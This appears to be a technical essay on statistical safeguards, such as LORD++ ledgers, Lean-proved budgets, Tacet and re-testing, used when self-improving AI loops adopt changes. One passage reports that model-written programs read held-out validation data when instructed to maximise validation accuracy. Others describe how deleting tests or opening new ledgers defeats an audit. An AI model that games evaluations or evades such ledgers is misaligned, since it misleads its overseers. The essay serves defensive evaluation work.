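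To limit how many improvements a strict gate misses, SEA keeps the best solution to each task even if it rejects the harness that produced that solution. A rejected harness that produced a strong solution can be tested again.

The main experiment doesn't show whether the gate works, because Sengupta left it out of the live runs to save time. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result came from a single run. Even if these mechanisms never turned a success into a failure, the sign test would give p-values of 0.0625 and 0.031, so neither would meet a Bonferroni threshold for the two comparisons.

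### Familywise control for serious losses only

The SGM simulations suggest a way to combine the targets. Familywise control led to missed improvements there because it limited the adoption of harmless ties as strictly as the adoption of worse candidates. An operator can instead apply familywise control to the null hypothesis that the candidate is at least 5 points worse than the incumbent, and use LORD++ or a per-candidate test for improvement. A candidate must pass both tests to be adopted.

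The extra test rejects very few good candidates. In the earlier 2,000-task example, the candidate with a 1.5-point gain is 13 standard errors above the limit of a 5-point loss, so it almost always passes at the Bonferroni level of 0.00019. If the improvement test uses the 0.05 level, the candidate's chance of adoption stays near 91%, compared with 29% under familywise control of all worthless changes. The chance of ever adopting a candidate that loses 5 points or more is still at most 5% over all 260 tests.

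This works only for losses that appear in the average score. If a candidate deletes a customer's files on one task in 10,000, an evaluation with 2,000 tasks will miss the fault about 82% of the time, and no choice of error target changes that. For such faults, the operator has to restrict what the candidate can do.

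## What the ledger is worth when the assumptions fail

Anyone with a copy of a LORD++ ledger can check that its thresholds are correct. But correct thresholds don't guarantee an error rate below 5%, which also depends on how the operator ran the tests.

### What an auditor can recompute

An auditor who has α, W0, the schedule γ and the sequence of decisions can recompute every threshold and the wealth after each step. In the worked ledger, the threshold of 0.0348 at step 5 follows from these settings and the first four decisions. If the auditor also has the p-values, they can check that each decision followed the rule. They can recompute the p-values themselves if they have the results on every task.

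None of this shows how many adoptions are false, or whether some tests were left out of the ledger. If an operator deletes every failed test, each new candidate faces the first threshold, 0.0152, because no recorded failure has used any wealth. In independent tests of 100 candidates that tie with the incumbent, at least one would then pass about 78% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% in a complete ledger. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the ledger would begin with a candidate that passed at the correct threshold.

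Other faults are just as hard to see. The operator may have rerun a test with a new seed and kept the better result, or switched to another metric after seeing the results on both. The proposer may have seen results from the holdout.

A complete record does not control errors by itself. Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, describes a self-improvement loop that saves every diagnosis, candidate, test result, adoption and rejection in an append-only log. The software also saves the model's responses, so an auditor can replay a run without calling the model again. But by default the loop adopts a candidate if its score on held-out questions doesn't fall. In four of five runs on different splits of the data, held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the fifth it rose by only 1 point, and with the log's help Nakajima later concluded that the rule had let through changes within the range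 of noise. The loop used the same held-out questions to decide which changes to keep, so even the larger gains may be overstated.

### A machine-checked proof for LORD

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* tries to make bookkeeping errors impossible. A program written in Haskell runs every test. Its type rules, which the computer checks before the program runs, prevent it from testing a hypothesis without updating the budget. Language models write the code that produces each candidate, but the program chooses the data and the statistical test.

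The work includes a proof that LORD 2 controls the mFDR. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It needs four conditions, which the design meets in different ways:

| Condition | How the design meets it |
|---|---|
| A worthless candidate's p-value is valid | Assumption, with a supporting experiment |
| Each threshold depends only on past results | Type rules |
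| A worthless candidate's p-value is independent of the past | Separate validation data for every test |
| The thresholds stay within the budget | Lean proof, plus a separate proof about rounding |

The rounding proof addresses a very small error. In one constructed example, the computed threshold exceeded the available wealth by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The proof shows that such an excess cannot occur in runs of up to 10,000 tests with the settings used in the experiments.

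The condition that the design only assumes can fail by much more. In simulations comparing equally good models, a t-test that treated overlapping parts of the data as independent gave a p-value of 0.05 or less in 37% of comparisons. The design's own test, which compares the two models on separate held-out examples, did so in 4.9%.

The same t-test also gave misleading p-values on real data. Of five proposed improvements to a program that classifies wines, three had p-values below 0.0001 and passed the LORD thresholds. With the valid test, the smallest p-value was 0.125 and nothing passed. LORD's bookkeeping was correct with both tests. One of the three changes does help on this data, so the valid test missed a real improvement, probably because each test had so few examples.

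In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them real effects, LORD had an FDR of 1.1%, compared with 41% for testing each hypothesis at 0.05. But LORD detected 29% of the real effects, while testing at 0.05 detected 64%. The simulation generated valid p-values, so it doesn't test the assumption that failed in the wine example.

The Lean proof also covers less than an adoption loop needs. It establishes FDR control, as opposed to mFDR control, only for thresholds that don't depend on earlier rejections, and LORD's thresholds do depend on them. For LORD, the paper relies on Javanmard and Montanari's theorem, which requires independence, and argues that separate data provide it. Separate data don't provide it in an adoption loop, for the reasons given earlier, and even the mFDR proof needs the argument about random null hypotheses.

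The design's protection against leaked data is better supported by evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 50 programs under each set of instructions and knew exactly where the validation file was. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to read the file. When the instructions rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation data it could find, every working program read it. The same programs could not read the file when they ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that did not contain it.

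The main program still does not use the sandbox, which is a separate component. The sandbox also can't hide a public benchmark that a program can load from a software library. Nothing in the design stops a proposer from choosing a weak baseline, which would make any candidate look good.

### Tacet: tracking what each test has read

*TACET* (Abuah, 2026) describes a Python-based language for statistical comparisons. The analyst loads the results through one function and declares what counts as a single unit of evidence and how the units are grouped. Every number computed from these results then carries a "footprint", a list of the units it depends on.

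If the analyst selects all tasks from one code library, the footprint shrinks to those tasks, but it stays at full size if the analyst selects the tasks that the incumbent failed, because finding the failures meant reading every result. Tacet permanently marks the sample of failed tasks as chosen by outcome. The sample then can't count as planned in advance or get a one-sided test, which is easier to pass in the expected direction. Tacet still allows a two-sided test on it but does not correct the p-value for the selection.

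The declared groups determine which test the analyst may use. Abuah applied this rule to the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, where 134 submissions imply 8,911 claims that one system beats another. The 468 tasks that at least one submission solved come from 12 code repositories. Taking the claims in the order a reader meets them, Tacet's budget supports 5,518 if every task counts as independent, but none if results within a repository may be related.

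A test with 12 groups can't give a p-value below 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, even if it is one-sided. In the worked ledger, if no earlier candidate had passed, a candidate tested this way could no longer pass from step 8 onwards.

Tacet's budget is a simple form of alpha-investing. By default it stakes half of the current wealth on each test and adds α/2 after a success. A Lean proof shows that this controls a close variant of the mFDR if:

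- the ledger contains every test;
- results are related only in the ways the analyst declared;
- each worthless candidate's p-value is valid given the past;
- the reward and starting wealth stay within set limits.

The default settings guarantee the last condition at the usual error targets, but the analyst has to be right about the others. In 2,000 simulated leaderboards of equally good systems, with the same budget rule and a 5% target throughout, the mFDR was 1.5% when the test allowed for groups and 64% when it treated all tasks as independent.

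Leaving tests out of the ledger is also a serious problem. Abuah found that when an analyst deletes every failed claim, the mFDR exceeds 5% after about five tests. Starting a new ledger for each claim also bypasses the budget, because each ledger comes with new wealth. In a related simulation with no real effects, splitting the tests among 10 separate budgets gave an mFDR of 5.6%, and splitting them among 100 gave 40%.

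By default, an analyst can also see the p-value of a failed comparison and resubmit the comparison under another name. Two optional settings prevent this if the analyst turns on both.

Abuah designed Tacet for an honest analyst who makes mistakes. Tacet keeps the wealth as an ordinary number in the analyst's own program, where other code can change it. An operator whose proposer writes and runs code should therefore keep the ledger somewhere the proposer can't reach. Abuah says only an outside record with timestamps can show that an analyst has not deleted tests or opened new ledgers.

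### What a heuristic ledger still does

If nobody can show that the assumptions hold, the ledger is a sensible rule with no guaranteed error rate. It still rations tests and requires stronger evidence from a proposer that keeps failing. It also fixes each threshold before the result is known, so a team can't loosen it for a candidate it likes.

These benefits weaken once false adoptions pass and add to the budget, as in the earlier style example.

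A statement such as "FDR 5%" can also make the ledger seem more reliable than it is. A reader may think someone found that 5% of adoptions were false, when 5% is only the target the operator chose and would be the same even if every adoption were false. A clearer statement would be "LORD++ with a 5% target", followed by the unchecked assumptions and the result of the latest re-test.

### Measuring the share of false adoptions

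An operator can estimate the real share of false adoptions by re-testing a random sample of past adoptions. For each one, the operator runs the adopted version and the version it replaced on sealed data that nobody has used to create or select candidates, then scores both against trusted labels. The estimate doesn't depend on whether the original ledger was complete or its p-values were valid.

Suppose a share π of adoptions are false. The chance that a random sample of 60 adoptions contains no false ones is at most (1 − π)^60. This is below 5% if π is above about 4.9%, so finding no false adoptions in the sample gives a 95% upper bound on π of about 4.9%. Finding one raises the bound to 7.7%, and finding two raises it to 10.1%.

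A small ledger allows a tighter conclusion. If a ledger has only 100 adoptions and a random sample of 60 contains no false ones, the operator can be 95% confident that at most three of the 100 are false. An operator with 40 adoptions can re-test them all.

These figures hold only if the re-test recognises every false adoption, but re-tests are noisy too. To allow for this, the operator can count an adoption as sound only if it passes a new sign test at a strict level, such as 0.0004. The chance that one or more false adoptions among the 60 pass is then at most 2.4%, even if every re-test uses the same tasks. If the operator allows another 2.5% for the choice of sample, 60 passes out of 60 give a 95% upper bound of about 6.0% on the share of adoptions that are false.

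The sealed set has to be large. Suppose it contains 10,000 tasks and the two versions differ on 5% of them. An adoption with a real gain of 1.5 points then passes the re-test more than 99.9% of the time, but one with a gain of half a point passes only about 13% of the time. Many small improvements would fail, which would make the upper bound much higher than the true share of false adoptions.

Re-testing 60 adoptions on 10,000 tasks can produce 1.2 million answers to score, which is practical if the tasks have known answers but not if people have to judge each one. An operator who relies on human judgment could start by re-testing a random sample of the most expensive or risky changes, and limit the conclusion to that group.

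The re-test measures past adoptions, so it can't guarantee that next year's will be sound. If the sealed tasks are recent, the re-test also shows whether a change helps now, which may differ from whether it helped when the operator adopted it. Once the proposer has seen the results, the operator needs new sealed data for the next audit.

### Using outcomes that arrive later

An operator may also want the ledger to respond to what live traffic or a re-test reveals. GAIF (generalized alpha-investing with feedback), the method in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, does this by adding back to the LORD++ budget what it spent on candidates that feedback later confirms as real improvements. The new threshold is

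α_t = LORD++ threshold + Σ γ_(t−j)·α_j·θ_j

where the sum covers past candidates whose true status is known, and θ_j is 1 if candidate j was a real improvement and 0 if it was not. In the worked ledger, suppose the operator learns before step 5 that both adoptions were real improvements. The threshold at step 5 rises from 0.0348 to 0.0449.

The method also works if feedback is late or covers only adopted candidates, but late feedback recovers less wealth under this formula. The γ values are indexed from the original test, so most of the recovered wealth may be allotted to tests that have already run by the time feedback arrives. With the ledger's schedule, feedback that first counts 20 steps after a test recovers only about 3% of that test's threshold. The general definition of GAIF would also allow the operator to spread the full amount over the tests after the feedback arrives.

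GAIF controls the mFDR if each worthless candidate's p-value is valid given both the past decisions and the feedback. Controlling the FDR also requires independence. Both guarantees require correct feedback. If a re-test wrongly confirms a worthless candidate, the operator gets back budget that should not have been returned.

Feedback that an adoption was false has no effect on the thresholds. In that case θ_j is 0 and the threshold is the same as under LORD++, so the operator keeps the reward for that adoption. The theorem permits this because it assumes valid p-values, but many false adoptions would be a reason to doubt that assumption.

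The operator therefore needs a separate rule for stopping. If 5% of adoptions were false, a random sample of 60 adoptions would contain seven or more false ones only about 3% of the time. The operator could decide in advance to pause adoptions if a sample contains at least seven false ones, and to check the evaluation before continuing.

### What a ledger entry must record

To make the ledger's claims checkable, the operator should write most of each entry before the test starts. At a minimum, it should contain:

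| Written before the test | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Entry number and an outside timestamp | Whether entries are missing or out of order |
| Working copies of the candidate and incumbent | Whether the adoption passes a later re-test |
| Null hypothesis, metric, margin and verifier version | Whether the operator changed the question after seeing results |
| Statistical test, number of tasks, number of runs, seeds and stopping rule | Whether the operator reran the test or stopped early |
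| Task list, related groups and earlier uses of the tasks | Whether the test allowed for related tasks and holdout reuse |
| Feedback that the proposer received from earlier tests | Whether holdout results could have shaped the candidate |
| α, W0, γ and the threshold | Whether the budget calculation is correct |

After the test, the operator adds the p-value, the decision and both versions' results on every task to the ledger. The operator records any later re-test or reversal as a new entry, so the original stays unchanged.

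LORD++ should deduct the threshold when the ledger entry opens, so that a crashed or abandoned test counts as a failure. The Haskell design instead treats a crash as "no result" and leaves the budget unchanged, which is safe only if the chance of a crash doesn't depend on how well the candidate performs on the validation data.

Each ledger entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and the operator can send every new fingerprint to an outside party. If someone then removed or changed an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. This doesn't reveal a test that the operator never entered. To detect those tests, someone independent of the proposer can hold the evaluation tasks, release them only for a numbered entry and keep a list of releases for an auditor to compare with the ledger. If the operator keeps a copy of released tasks, further tests on them would not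 appear on the list, so the independent holder should supply fresh tasks for each entry.
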